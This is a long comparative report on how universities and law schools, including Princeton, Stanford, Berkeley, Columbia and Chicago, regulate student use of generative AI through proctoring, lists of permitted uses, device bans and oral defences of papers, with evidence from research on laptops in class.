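Princeton's proctors don't interfere during the exam, but they note what they see, report it to the Honor Committee and testify if asked. Gordin argued that this could reduce both wrongful findings and missed cases, which is plausible because the committee will now have an observer who isn't competing with the accused for grades. AI-related cases had already been rising, according to The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026), and they may rise further simply because proctors are now watching.

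Stanford made a milder change. It had also banned proctoring and relied on students to report each other, until it began a proctoring pilot in 2024. Its Faculty Senate voted unanimously on 23 April 2026 to permit proctoring, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026). Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group behind the pilot, said the old system placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to either cheat to keep up or inform on their peers. Instructors in the pilot reported less frustration among students and clearer standards, but these impressions don't show how much cheating fell.

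Since 1 September, Stanford instructors have been able to proctor but don't have to. The university recommends that all sections of a course follow the same practice (*Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring*, 2026). Dartmouth gave its instructors a similar choice in June 2024, and some have since switched to handwritten, in-person exams (Dartmouth, *Exams and Proctoring*).

None of these changes applies to the kind of writing described in Boston University's learning outcome. Princeton's new rule covers only in-class exams. Students still do papers, problem sets and take-home exams unobserved, and a different disciplinary committee handles suspected violations on them.

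### Supervised writing and speed

A two-hour essay exam does not test "sustained" writing, because it rewards students who write quickly and leaves almost no time for revision, which is explicitly part of Boston University's outcome. A student who writes 800 words an hour can develop an argument at twice the length of one who writes 400, even if the two would produce equally good papers given three weeks.

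Colleges can reduce this problem without giving up supervision. An instructor can allow two hours for a question that most students could answer in one. Students can also write one paper across several supervised sessions, leaving their drafts in the room each time, although a seminar that meets once a week would lose a lot of discussion time.

The other option is to let students write at home and then question them about the paper. In *Students just need to know where they stand on AI*, Otley (2026), an education officer at a students' union in Manchester, says she loved her own oral assessment because she knew her topic thoroughly. But participants in the Quality Assurance Agency's research raised accessibility concerns about spoken assessment. Some students also told the agency that collecting drafts felt like a check on whether they had cheated. For a long paper, I would still choose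 a discussion over an exam because it tests the work the student spent weeks on.

### Staff time

Almost every alternative to the ordinary essay takes longer to run. The Quality Assurance Agency held round tables with 74 staff from 54 institutions, who repeatedly said workload limited how far and how fast they could change. A portfolio of drafts takes longer to mark than a final essay, and one participant described a "ripple of fear" among markers at the prospect of 70 pages of evidence. The participants were volunteers already working on the problem, so less engaged colleagues may be even more reluctant.

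The staff time required depends heavily on class size. A 15-minute discussion with each student takes four and a half hours in a seminar of 18 and 75 hours in a lecture course of 300. Proctoring takes far fewer hours because a handful of staff can watch 300 people at once, but it requires large rooms and separate arrangements for students with disabilities. Poehlmann called this "a huge ask on faculty right now". Stanford wants its testing centre to take more of those students and is considering evening exams.

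The current system also takes time. A UK participant said that gathering and weighing the evidence in an AI misconduct case is "enormously time-consuming". Staff could spend some of that time on discussions with students instead. A department could also save time by checking unaided writing thoroughly once or twice in a degree, which is all that an outcome requires, and not checking it in other courses.

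### Different rules in the same university

Boston University's requirement applies only to English majors. The university's separate Writing Program, which teaches almost every undergraduate, is making its own adjustments to AI, according to BU Today's *For 25 Years, the CAS Writing Program Has Been the Backbone* (2026). A student could be instructed to use a chatbot for one paper but commit misconduct by using it for the next.

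At Harvard, rules on AI in senior theses vary widely by department. Only 18 of the college's 50 concentrations (majors) have department-wide limits, according to *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses* (Connolly and Rose, 2026). Six ban AI at every stage, while ten allow it for research or data analysis but not for writing. Another 17 leave the question to students and their advisers, and 14 are still working on a policy.

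In the UK, this kind of inconsistency was the most common AI concern in the Quality Assurance Agency's reviews of institutions. Staff described programmes where one module leader allows what another treats as misconduct. Students also have to guess what their marker will tolerate, which may differ from the written rule. Some universities let students refuse to use AI on principle, while others require it with no alternative. The share of UK students who say their university has a clear policy on AI in assessed work rose from 63% in 2024 to 81% in 2026, but students in the agency's focus groups were still confused about what they were allowed to do.

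A single AI rule for every course would be a mistake, since a programming course and a poetry seminar have different reasons to allow or forbid AI. Abrahams and McVitty (2026) argue that a single set of rules no longer works in *Keeping the learning real in the AI age*, part of a project by the UK higher education publication Wonkhe and the study-support company Studiosity. They want departments to set different rules within a broadly consistent framework, and universities to help students understand the differences. They consider supervised assessment useful in the right place but "certainly not a panacea".

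The project draws on a review of policies and three online round tables, only one of them with students, and Studiosity has a commercial interest in universities choosing support over punishment. But the Quality Assurance Agency reached a similar conclusion from 173 review reports and its own interviews. Otley agrees from the students' perspective. She doesn't mind that one module allows AI and the next forbids it, but the rules feel arbitrary when nobody explains why. She also wants an official checkpoint where students can go over how they produced their work before submitting it.

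Boston's English Department meets this standard fairly well, because its outcome gives students a reason for the ban. Harvard may be moving towards a common framework. On 2 September its college dean, David Deming, proposed a "barbell approach" that would allow AI in some areas, prohibit it in others and replace take-home exams, according to *This Year I Believe We Must Act* (Urundul and Binyamin, 2026). The college still had no common rule for theses when Connolly and Rose published their review later that month.

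## Berkeley and Columbia law schools: lists of permitted and forbidden uses

Unlike Harvard College, the law schools at Berkeley and Columbia each have an AI rule that applies to every course unless the instructor sets a different one. Both schools list what students may and may not do with AI. Columbia allows AI at most stages of writing a paper, while Berkeley allows it at only one.

### Berkeley's bans

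Berkeley forbids students to use AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing any work submitted for credit", according to LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026). The policy's examples of forbidden uses include asking a chatbot to brainstorm a thesis (conceptualizing), propose a structure (outlining), summarise a legal rule for the paper (drafting), identify repetitive passages (revising) or correct the grammar (editing). Students also may not write a paper in another language and have AI translate it into English. The policy took effect in summer 2026 and covers the school's 1,120 students, according to GovTech's *Plagiarism Issues Prompt UC Berkeley Law School to Ban AI*.

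Students may not use AI for any purpose in exams. Berkeley has also converted a number of take-home exams into supervised ones, which students write on software that locks down their computers. These measures help enforce the ban in those exams, while for papers the school relies on the rule alone.

Berkeley also bans students from uploading assignments, readings, slides, class recordings and other course materials to generative AI systems, which limits even the uses it permits. Chris Hoofnagle, the professor who drafted the policy, says students can still use AI to tutor themselves and prepare for class. But a student who is confused by a set of slides has to describe the problem to the chatbot in her own words instead of uploading them. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls this an intellectual-property rule "wearing AI clothing", according to TaxProf Blog's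 *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026). He is probably right that the rule does more to protect professors' ownership of their materials than students' thinking, although keeping recordings out of chatbots also protects classmates who spoke in class.

When writing a paper, students may use AI only to identify sources, such as cases, statutes and articles. They are responsible for checking whatever it finds.

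Instructors can replace the default if they do so in writing, notify students, and require them to disclose any authorised AI use. ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students* describes professors as seeking exemptions, but Hoofnagle told the New York Times that they don't have to get the dean's approval or give a reason. A student who is unsure about a use must get a written answer from the instructor before trying it.

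### Why Berkeley gave up its 2023 rules

Berkeley's first AI policy, from April 2023, let students use AI for research and to correct grammar. It barred them from using AI in exams or to compose assignments, though professors could set their own terms then too. The UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Berkeley's Law School* (2023) reproduces a Reuters report in which Hoofnagle, who also worked on that policy, said AI would soon be in all the major legal search tools and he thought "it will be impossible to tell students they can't use it".

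Three years later Hoofnagle considered the old policy "too liberal". It had allowed grammar correction and, by his account, brainstorming, and both caused trouble. When the school accused students of having AI write their work, they replied that they had only used it to correct their grammar. He called this a "get out of jail free" card because it was hard to disprove, since a request to fix grammar could return a substantially different paper. The new policy forbids using AI to correct grammar, so students who give that reply now admit a violation.

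Students turned in papers saying they had solved legal problems while brainstorming with ChatGPT. Hoofnagle says others had already published the solutions, which made the students' claims plagiarism. He also saw more and more assignments with weak legal reasoning. Meanwhile, the models had become capable of writing a graduate-level research paper in minutes.

The school's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, gave a simpler reason, that "we want to be grading the students' work", according to UCLA Faculty Association's *AI Ban at Berkeley Law* (2026). Hoofnagle adds that the purpose of a class is for students to write the best paper they can themselves, even if AI might help them hand in a better one. He compares a new law student to a second grader who shouldn't have a calculator yet. He argues that people who can't analyse a case themselves won't recognise a good argument from a chatbot.

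### Citations to sources that do not exist

If a paper cites a source that doesn't exist, Berkeley presumes that the student used AI in a prohibited way. The school has to show only that the source doesn't exist. The student must then give a good enough reason to drop the presumption.

*Inside Berkeley Law's New AI Policy*, a commentary by the legal software company Clio, quotes the rule in full. Neither it nor LawNext describes how a student can rebut the presumption or how much evidence she needs, but some replies ought to count. If she mistyped a case name or volume number, she can produce the real case and point to the passage she relied on. If she copied the citation from an article that was itself wrong, she was careless, but she can produce the article to show that the presumption is mistaken.

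A student accused of citing an invented case might reply that she used AI only to find sources. Berkeley permits this, though chatbots are prone to invent cases when they search for sources. A log of her search could show that her AI use was allowed, but it would also show that she never opened the case she cited, which breaks her separate duty to check her research. A fair panel would treat that as carelessness about sources, not as if a chatbot had written her paper.

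Clio argues that Berkeley's one permitted use, finding cases, is the task general-purpose chatbots do worst of all those students might give them. It says Berkeley should have distinguished these chatbots from legal tools that link each citation to a real case, a distinction in which Clio has a commercial interest. Its argument is also weaker than it looks, because an invented case is the easiest AI error to catch. A student who opens every case before citing it will discover that one doesn't exist, but she may miss an important exception that a chatbot left out of a summary.

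Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology* has a nearly identical sentence, but the presumption is only of "generative AI use", without the word "prohibited". The omission matters less than it might seem, because Stanford students need an instructor's written permission before AI generates citations for submitted work. A student who claims to have used AI only to generate citations has therefore usually admitted to a violation. Stanford also states the penalties for unauthorised use, which can include an F for the work and a referral to the university's disciplinary office.

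The presumption fits what students will face as lawyers. GovTech cites a count of nearly 1,400 cases, 957 of them in the United States, in which courts found that filings cited precedents that AI had invented or misrepresented. But the presumption will not catch most of what worries Berkeley, since Hoofnagle says the typical problem in student papers is poor analysis of real cases.

### What Columbia permits

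Columbia's policy defines AI broadly, covering chatbots, specialised legal tools such as Harvey, and the AI features inside Grammarly and the research databases Lexis and Westlaw. This addresses a complaint about the first wave of law school rules from Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school. In ABA Journal's *Profs trade notes as law schools write generative AI policies*, he argued that students should refuse to certify that they had used no AI, because it was already in so many programs that they might have used it without knowing. Columbia's broad definition is workable because the policy permits much of what it covers.

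Columbia Law School treats the following uses as support for learning:

- **Study:** explaining legal concepts, summarising the student's own notes, inventing practice problems, and playing the opponent in a mock oral argument.
- **Research:** finding cases and scholarship, summarising them and organising the results.
- **Writing:** criticising an argument, suggesting clearer or shorter phrasing, and correcting spelling and grammar.

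Students may not have AI do the legal analysis that an assignment is meant to assess, and they may not submit text that AI wrote. Paraphrasing AI text doesn't make it the student's own. In exams, every word must come from the student, and nobody may enter a current exam question into an AI tool. Students also may not use AI during class unless the instructor allows it.

Help with phrasing is hard to distinguish from ghostwriting. If a student asks a chatbot for a clearer version of each of a paper's 40 paragraphs, it will have composed most of the sentences, though she supplied the ideas. Columbia says she must judge each suggestion for herself and be able to defend both her arguments and her wording. A student who can't explain her work has failed to meet the policy's expectations, regardless of what anyone can prove about her use of AI. This resembles Boston University's approach to its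 English majors, since an instructor can test it by asking questions. But Columbia doesn't require instructors to ask them, so for now that depends on who teaches the seminar.

Students must also disclose any AI use that contributes to written work. Columbia hopes this will let instructors see how students use AI and give them better feedback. Even if they disclose it, students can't present AI-generated work as their own independent work in a way that materially misrepresents their effort.

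Columbia's reasons overlap with Berkeley's. A task force that began work in autumn 2025 had to work out how to teach students to reason without relying on AI while also making them fluent in it. It concluded that training students on particular tools was a poor use of time, because the tools may be obsolete by graduation. The dean, Daniel Abebe, wrote in *2026–2027 Academic Policy on Student Use of AI* that the question was now how to engage with AI, not whether to. The schools differ mainly over timing. Hoofnagle wants students to learn the basics first, while Columbia is adding AI training to orientation and AI modules to some first-year courses. Columbia still expects some first-year instructors to restrict or ban AI.

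### One seminar paper under both policies

Suppose a third-year student is writing a paper for a privacy law seminar on whether the police should need a warrant to get months of doorbell-camera footage of a man from the neighbour who owns the camera. Her instructor has left the school's default rule in place.

| What she asks AI to do | Berkeley | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a topic | Forbidden | Unclear, so she must ask her instructor |
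| Find relevant cases | Allowed | Allowed, and AI may summarise them |
| Look for weaknesses in her argument | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Correct her grammar | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure |

A Columbia student who asks a chatbot for ten paper topics and picks one risks breaking the rules. Columbia lists brainstorming among the possible uses of AI in its clinics, where students work for real clients, but not among the permitted uses for papers. It also bars AI from replacing the student's role in "originating the intellectual content" of her work. Columbia does allow her to study by asking a chatbot to explain recent developments in privacy law, and Berkeley would probably count this as self-tutoring. But if she got the idea for her paper from that explanation, it would be hard for her or anyone else to say whether the chatbot had conceptualized it.

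Both schools let students use AI to find cases such as *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's past location records. Columbia students can also read an AI summary to decide whether the case is relevant, but must review the case carefully before citing it. Berkeley students are supposed to get only the case's name from AI, which is difficult because Lexis and Westlaw now show AI summaries in ordinary searches. Hoofnagle admits that there is no simple answer and that Berkeley "obviously can't ban search".

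A law student plans to argue that months of camera footage reveal as much about a person as his phone's location data does. If she tests the argument on a chatbot, it might produce the objection that the camera records only what any neighbour could see from the window. At Columbia, she can use that objection if she discloses that it came from the chatbot and works out the reply herself. If the chatbot also writes the reply, it has done the analysis that the paper was supposed to assess.

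Berkeley's rule would cover even an objection raised by AI, because it would help the student conceptualize or revise her paper. A classmate could raise the same objection, which is why Chandler complains that Berkeley regulates "the medium of inquiry rather than the cognitive operation". His complaint is fair when applied to a single objection. But a classmate won't supply 30 objections at midnight and then offer to answer them, and a student who can get that from AI may never learn to find the weak spot in her own argument.

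**Correcting grammar.** Columbia lets her use AI to fix her grammar and tighten her sentences, but Berkeley requires her to proofread without it. If she followed Columbia's rules at all four steps, with her instructor's permission for the first, she would break Berkeley's default rule at three of them.

### The objection that lawyers use these tools

"Judges are using these tools. Law firms are using these tools," Linna said in Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026). In a worldwide survey cited by GovTech, 80% of large law firms said they were using AI or exploring its use, though "exploring" can mean very little. In JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*, Donald Tobin, one of the Maryland professors who tested GPT-5.5 on their own exams, and his research assistant Samuel Irwin point out that professional rules also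 require lawyers to be competent with technology. They think students should first learn to criticise an AI-written analysis in a classroom, where a mistake affects their grade rather than a client's liberty.

They also point out that the lawyers courts have punished for citing invented cases all trained in law schools without AI. That proves little, because almost every practicing lawyer trained before these tools existed, including those who use them carefully.

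Hoofnagle agrees that lawyers need to learn AI, and says students ask for AI courses after seeing law firms use it during their summer jobs. He points out that Berkeley offers such courses and that any professor can opt out of the ban. Jonathan Glater, a colleague, supports the ban in introductory classes but said it would be "weird" to prohibit AI in an advanced class that prepares students to use it in practice. He thinks the policy is flexible enough for him to teach with AI.

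This is a good defence of a rule for first-year students, but as Bob Ambrogi objects in LawNext, the default applies in all three years. A third-year student therefore gets less practice unless her instructors opt out. Chandler calls the "only a default" argument rhetorical packaging, because students will fear the ban and employers will read it. How much harm the default does depends largely on how many upper-level instructors opt out, and no one has published figures yet.

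In *Making sense of school-wide AI policies*, Derek Bruff, who writes a newsletter on teaching, welcomed Berkeley's policy as a more coherent approach than leaving every course to make its own rule. The more instructors opt out of the default, the less coherent the rules become. Columbia is less worried about inconsistency because it considers a range of rules good preparation for workplaces that will have their own.

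Berkeley's dean said on 17 September 2026 that the school would probably start offering a certificate for law students who study legal issues related to AI, according to Law360's *Berkeley Plans AI Certificate Program For Law Students*. He said these issues run from intellectual property to the First Amendment and that isolated classes can't cover them. Berkeley already has a certificate in AI law and regulation for its LL.M., a master's degree in law, according to National Jurist's *Berkeley Law expands AI law and regulation LL.M. certificate offerings*. The new certificate would only partly answer Linna and Tobin, because a student could become an expert on copyright in AI-generated images without ever having to find a mistake in an AI-written brief.

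### Breaches that leave no trace

Nearly everyone who commented on the policy when it came out, supporters and critics alike, thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, according to TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A student who uses her own phone to ask a chatbot for a thesis and then writes the paper herself leaves no evidence for an instructor to find. Clio warns that this rewards students who quietly ignore the rule. Under a grading curve, their higher marks also lower the marks of classmates who obeyed it.

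Hoofnagle doesn't really dispute this. According to The Law Reporters, he calls policing AI a "Sisyphean task" and told Reuters that he was nervous about the policy and "not sure it's going to work". He defends the policy by saying that Berkeley couldn't ignore the problem.

One advantage of the stricter rule is that the school now has to show only that AI helped with the writing at all, so it matters less if a detector can't tell an AI-edited paper from an AI-generated one.

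Linna worries that the rule will be "unfairly enforced" because professors will act on unreliable software and their own ideas about what AI writing looks like. Berkeley could guard against this by asking professors for evidence, such as a citation to an invented case, before they report a student.

Columbia has a smaller version of the same problem. Its students have less reason to hide AI use because so much of it is permitted, but instructors can't easily tell whether a disclosure is complete.

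### Grammar help and translation

Linna calls the bans on grammar and translation tools "extreme" and thinks they could hurt international students, non-native English speakers and first-generation college students most. He offers no figures, but his reasoning is sound for second-language writers. Without a grammar tool, a student who makes 20 grammatical errors a page has to spend hours proofreading, while classmates who make only two can spend that time on their arguments.

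Tobin and Irwin make a similar case for students with dyslexia and compare the ban to telling a student not to wear glasses in an exam. Students with disabilities can apply for an exception. Tobin and Irwin reply that these students shouldn't have to go through an office to get a basic tool, and a student whose only difficulty is that English is her third language may have no disability to report. The comparison with glasses fits a program that underlines a misspelled word better than a chatbot that rewrites the sentence, because glasses don't change what the student wrote.

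Columbia takes a middle position. Students may use AI to correct grammar, improve phrasing and translate foreign sources into English. They may not write a paper in their own language and submit a machine translation, because the school considers communicating in English a core skill for its students and for practising lawyers. The line is an odd one, since a Korean student can write a rough English draft and have AI polish every sentence, but she can't write a careful draft in Korean and have AI translate it, although the second paper may contain more of her own thinking. The rule makes sense only if composing in English, however badly, is part of what the assignment teaches. That is reasonable for a future lawyer in New York, but less so for a student who plans to practise in Seoul.

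Berkeley bans AI grammar correction because students who asked for corrections got rewritten papers. In a legal paper, changing one word in a quoted statute can change what the law appears to require. That justifies a ban on tools that rewrite text, but it doesn't explain why a student can't ask AI to mark her errors or repetitive passages and then fix them herself.

Other law schools have kept an exception for grammar. The University of Chicago's policy doesn't prohibit grammar correction, its deputy dean told the Daily Journal in May, and Suffolk University's early policy had students certify that they had used AI only for spelling and grammar. Berkeley tried a grammar exception and found that students used it as cover for other uses of AI. It could restore the exception if it required students to keep their uncorrected drafts. An instructor who suspected more than grammar help could then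 compare the two versions. A student could still have a chatbot write a clumsy first draft, but that student can already evade the total ban, and other students would again be allowed to use AI for proofreading.

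## The University of Chicago Law School: classes and exams without devices

In the University of Chicago Law School's *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy*, AI committee chair William Hubbard says lists like Berkeley's and Columbia's are "no longer workable" because everything students and lawyers do will soon have AI built into it. The school's strategy, which took effect with the autumn 2026 quarter, mostly controls the conditions in which students work. First-year students, or 1Ls, attend their core classes without laptops, tablets or phones and take exams without the internet. The rules loosen after the first year, but every student must answer a professor's questions in person about a long research paper.

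### What the school still allows

The rule covers every electronic device, whether or not it runs AI, and applies only in the classroom. Some headlines called it a ban on AI, including the Law Society Gazette's *Chicago U law school bans AI use in classes* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Law Schools Outlaw AI Amid Fears of Stunted Academic Growth*. The first is nearly true of core 1L classes, since a student with no device can't open a chatbot. But the school has also negotiated licences that give students the AI tools practising lawyers use.

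The school wants its teaching to be "AI-resilient", meaning that classes and assessments should reward sustained effort and discourage students from handing work to AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Hub* (2026) adds that this doesn't mean trying to "AI-proof" the entire curriculum. Students may ask AI to clarify background concepts while they read before class, or to write practice problems. Hubbard also likes the idea of students having AI quiz them on their class notes.

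The important question is whether using AI leaves the student doing more or less of the thinking. Suppose a 1L is preparing *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case that many contracts courses use. A mill stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and the carrier taking the shaft to the makers of a new one was late. The court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to expect them. If the student asks a chatbot what a crankshaft does, she will follow the case more easily. If she asks for a summary and never opens the case, she has used the chatbot to replace the reading. Nobody can see which she did at home, so the distinction would make a poor misconduct rule. The school mainly uses it to guide the design of classes and exams, where it works better.

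| Part of the degree | Students covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Core courses | All 1Ls | No devices in class; exams in class without internet, electronic files or apps |
| Legal research and writing | All 1Ls | Students write without AI, and also learn to use it |
| Electives | Mainly second- and third-years, and 1Ls in spring | The core-course rules apply unless the instructor changes them |
| Substantial research paper | All JD students, starting with the second-years of 2026–27 | Independent writing, then an oral discussion in person |
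| Clinics | Students who enrol | Each clinic sets its own rules for work with and without AI |

### Core classes and exams

The device ban is a pilot for the 2026–27 academic year and covers every section of nine core courses, including Contracts, Torts and Criminal Law. Professors can appoint "scribes" who type notes for the whole class and can allow devices for a particular activity such as a poll. Students with disabilities can get exceptions.

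The ban is meant to protect class discussion. Chicago teaches these courses by the Socratic method, in which a professor calls on a student and tests her answers with further questions. Hubbard told the Financial Times that AI is getting in the way of such debates, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away*. In a class on *Hadley*, for example, a professor might ask whether the carrier would have had to pay if the miller had warned it that the mill would stand idle. A student with a laptop can type this question into a chatbot and read out the reply. Without a laptop, she has to work out an answer or admit that she can't, and either response helps the professor decide what to explain next. Raised laptop lids also hide the hesitation that instructors use to judge whether a class is following, according to an analysis in Law360 Canada.

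The exam rule protects the grade because even a student who had a chatbot summarise every case all autumn must still analyse a new set of facts alone. The rule also excludes electronic files, so she can't paste in a passage that AI wrote the week before.

Chicago had already restricted technology in class in 2008, when its dean, Saul Levmore, barred internet use after visitors and students reported how much browsing went on. He wrote that one student would start shopping for shoes and "within twenty minutes an entire row is shoe shopping", according to *UChicago Law Bans In-Class Internet Use*. Individual professors have also banned devices over the years. But in July 2026 Chicago appeared to be the only law school with a categorical rule for all core 1L courses, according to TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026).

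### Why the rules are strictest for beginners

The University of Chicago Law School gives two reasons for treating 1Ls differently. One is that they learn by struggling, even with ideas that are second nature to experienced lawyers. Hubbard says shortcuts can be very useful at work but do great damage in education, where the whole point is to do things the hard way. The other is that students are least able to judge AI output in their first year.

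A chatbot might tell a first-year law student that under *Hadley* a party must pay for any loss it could foresee. A contracts lawyer would notice the omission, because the test is what the parties could foresee when they made the contract, not what they learned later. A beginner has no reason to doubt a clear, confidently worded sentence that is almost right, and she would have to read the case to check it.

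This second reason has weakened somewhat as AI has improved. In the Stanford experiment on contract law questions, professors flagged a smaller share of AI answers than of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning. Chicago's own advice also assumes that AI is fairly reliable, since a beginner who asks it to clarify a background concept can't easily judge the reply. The argument about struggle is stronger, because a student who reads even a perfect chatbot account of *Hadley* still hasn't practised getting a rule out of a judgment.

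### Writing with AI and without it

First-year legal research and writing includes work with AI, because many students will have to use it in their first summer jobs. Students write without AI throughout the year, but they also use it for research, revision, further drafts and preparing for oral argument. They then go over their writing and their use of AI with an instructor. The school wants them to be able to assess and improve what an AI tool produces by the end of the year.

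For example, a student might write her own memo on whether a late supplier owes damages, ask AI to criticise it, and show her instructor which suggestions she rejected and why. This would give her practice in the judgement that beginners lack. But if she writes the first draft at home, the device ban can't stop her from using AI to write it. So the course will depend partly on trust, and partly on instructors knowing their students' writing well enough to notice a sudden change.

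Professors teaching electives can drop the device ban and the closed exams. The school encourages them to experiment with midterms, group projects and presentations, and some already use custom chatbots as study aids. Clinics give students supervised practice with AI on real cases. The Immigrants' Rights Clinic, for example, uses VisaLaw.AI. Each clinic is writing its own policy to keep AI errors out of court filings.

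Every instructor at Chicago must put an AI policy in the syllabus and explain it in class, and students must follow it. For an elective that ends in a take-home paper, the policy will probably still have to list what students may use AI for. That list would have the same problems with grammar help and missing evidence as the rules at Berkeley and Columbia.

### Questioning students about their papers

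Every Chicago student must write a substantial research paper to earn the JD, the standard US law degree. The paper must contain original ideas and independent research, and the student must revise it in response to faculty comments. Students must now also discuss the paper in person with the supervising professor, either one to one or as a presentation to a class, after handing in a complete draft or the final version.

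The school kept the writing unsupervised so that students would still spend weeks working independently on one project. It also thinks the discussion would be worth having even if AI did not exist, because lawyers have to defend their ideas on the spot in court and in negotiations.

At Chicago, the student writing about doorbell cameras would have to answer questions about her reasoning. If she argues that the police need a warrant for months of a neighbour's footage, her professor might ask whether they need one for a single afternoon, or if the neighbour volunteers the recordings. A student who had AI write the paper may not remember the distinction the answer depends on.

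In LawNext, Ambrogi prefers this to surveillance or detection software because it tests the student's own knowledge. But a student could prepare to defend a chatbot's draft by having the chatbot ask her difficult questions. She would learn some privacy law, but not how to research and build an argument over several weeks. Questions about earlier drafts would be harder to prepare for, such as why she dropped a section or what she changed after the professor's comments in October.

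The strategy sets no grade for the discussion and no penalty for doing badly. Professors would be wise to hold it at the draft stage, when they can send a struggling student back to do more work without accusing her of anything. After she submits the final version, they may have to choose between accepting a paper she can't explain and starting a misconduct case.

### What the research on laptops shows

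The school bases the device ban on its own experience and on what it calls an emerging scholarly consensus that active, in-person engagement helps students learn. The strongest experiment on classroom laptops supports the ban, although the effect was modest. Carter, Greenberg and Walker (2017), in *The impact of computer usage on academic performance*, studied an economics course at West Point, the US military academy, and chose at random which classrooms could use computers. Students scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on the final exam in classrooms that allowed laptops than in classrooms that banned them. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 43rd.

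The trial covered 726 students in 50 classrooms, according to the researchers' account in Education Next, *Should Professors Ban Laptops?*. Some classrooms allowed only tablets, which students had to keep flat on the desk so the instructor could see the screen. Scores in those classrooms were 0.17 standard deviations lower, almost the same drop as with unrestricted laptops, even though only about 40% of students there used a device.

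The result may not fully apply to a law school. The researchers counted only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, because some professors had marked the essays generously to help students pass. Law exams consist largely of essays. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the students with computers took worse notes, got distracted or had instructors who taught differently.

The evidence on phones is similar. In a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students, collecting phones in class raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, and by more among first-year and weaker students, according to Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). But a study described in LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) found that phones can help when teachers build them into a lesson. Chicago's exception for class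 polls allows this kind of use.

The case for handwriting is less settled. *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier studies and found that students who took notes by hand did better than those who typed. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and larger when students could review their notes, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025). But other researchers who repeated the best-known experiment in favour of handwriting found no advantage, either in the repeat or in their own analysis of the combined evidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*.

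The only evidence here from a law school, however, found no such difference. Professor Ruth Colker let students choose, and the 25 who asked to use a laptop did as well as the 32 who didn't, even after she accounted for their admission test scores and earlier grades. Patrice (2018), in *Law Students Who Use Laptops Aren't Any Dumber Than Those Who Don't*, treats this as a good reason to let adults decide for themselves. But the class was small, and students chose their own group. Other research suggests that laptops also distract people sitting nearby. If so, both of Colker's groups may have done worse, and comparing them would not reveal it.

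None of these findings is about AI. The West Point trial ended seven years before ChatGPT came out, so it measured the harm from email, websites and typed notes. A laptop may do more harm now that students can also use it to answer the professor's questions. In LLRX's *Fine. Let's Talk About the Laptop Ban*, Julie Tedjeske Crane, a law librarian who teaches legal research, says she stopped giving ungraded quizzes in class because her students got so many answers right that she suspected them of using chatbots. But some students may use a chatbot to catch up on a point they missed. The trials give Chicago a decent reason to keep laptops closed in class, but they can't show what happens to students who use AI every evening, when the ban doesn't apply.

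### Objections to the device ban

Chicago says it will accommodate disabilities as the law requires. A student who needs a laptop because of a disability should therefore get one, but using it may reveal her disability to the whole class. Daphne Embry, a University of Toronto law student with ADHD, raised this concern about her own school's rules in National Magazine's *The flap over laptops*. In the same article, Ilhan Yusuf of the Disabled Law Students' Association said that some students there see accommodations as an advantage. The lawyer Eve Hill said in ABA Journal's *Do digital distractions justify law professors' prohibitions on laptops?* that some professors equate accommodations with cheating.

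Chicago's scribes could help with this, because a student who is typing might be taking notes for everyone. But they do little to hide why a student is typing unless professors appoint several and rotate them, and the school doesn't require professors to appoint any.

Scribes also partly address students' fear of losing a full record of the class. Crane points out that schools can share recordings and transcripts too, and that she gives students her own notes. When she once brought spare pens to a paper exercise, almost no one needed them. Her argument is convincing where professors provide all these records. But a Chicago student who writes slowly may have only her own notes if her professor hasn't appointed a scribe. Requiring a shared record of every class would solve this problem with fairly little effort.

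Ambrogi likes the idea of setting the strictest rules for first-year students but isn't sure this requires banning all devices. Chicago could block only the internet, as it did in 2008, and let students type. But a laptop can now get online through a student's phone, and some AI models run without any connection. A professor can enforce the full ban by looking around the room.

Other critics worry that students will be less prepared for work. ABA Journal's *University of Chicago Law School restricts AI, bans personal devices for 1Ls* reports that 48% of the 2022 law graduates who answered a survey said AI was an important part of their job. Those graduates left law school before ChatGPT existed, so they must have learned to use such chatbots afterwards, though the survey didn't measure how well they use them.

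Chicago replies that it does teach AI, in the writing course, the electives and the clinics. In its AI Lab, students have built LeaseChat, an application that helps people understand their leases. But the clinics and AI electives are optional, so a student who avoids them may get little training in AI after her first year. The school also consulted 15 alumni from law firms and AI companies, as well as young associates. Hubbard had expected conflicting advice, but he says they all told him not to let AI compromise how students learn. Their view carries some weight because they hire and train new lawyers, although the school chose whom to ask.

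### Toronto leaves the choice to instructors

The University of Toronto's Jackman Faculty of Law also has laptop-free classes this year, but each instructor decides whether to teach that way. Its *Framework for Laptop-free teaching* sets common rules that instructors must follow in laptop-free courses with 30 or more students. Students take notes by hand, on paper or on a tablet with a stylus. They also get a written record of each class, which can be AI-generated notes, notes from a rota of students with laptops, or the instructor's own slides and summaries. The record is optional in smaller seminars, since note-takers might discourage students from speaking freely about sensitive topics.

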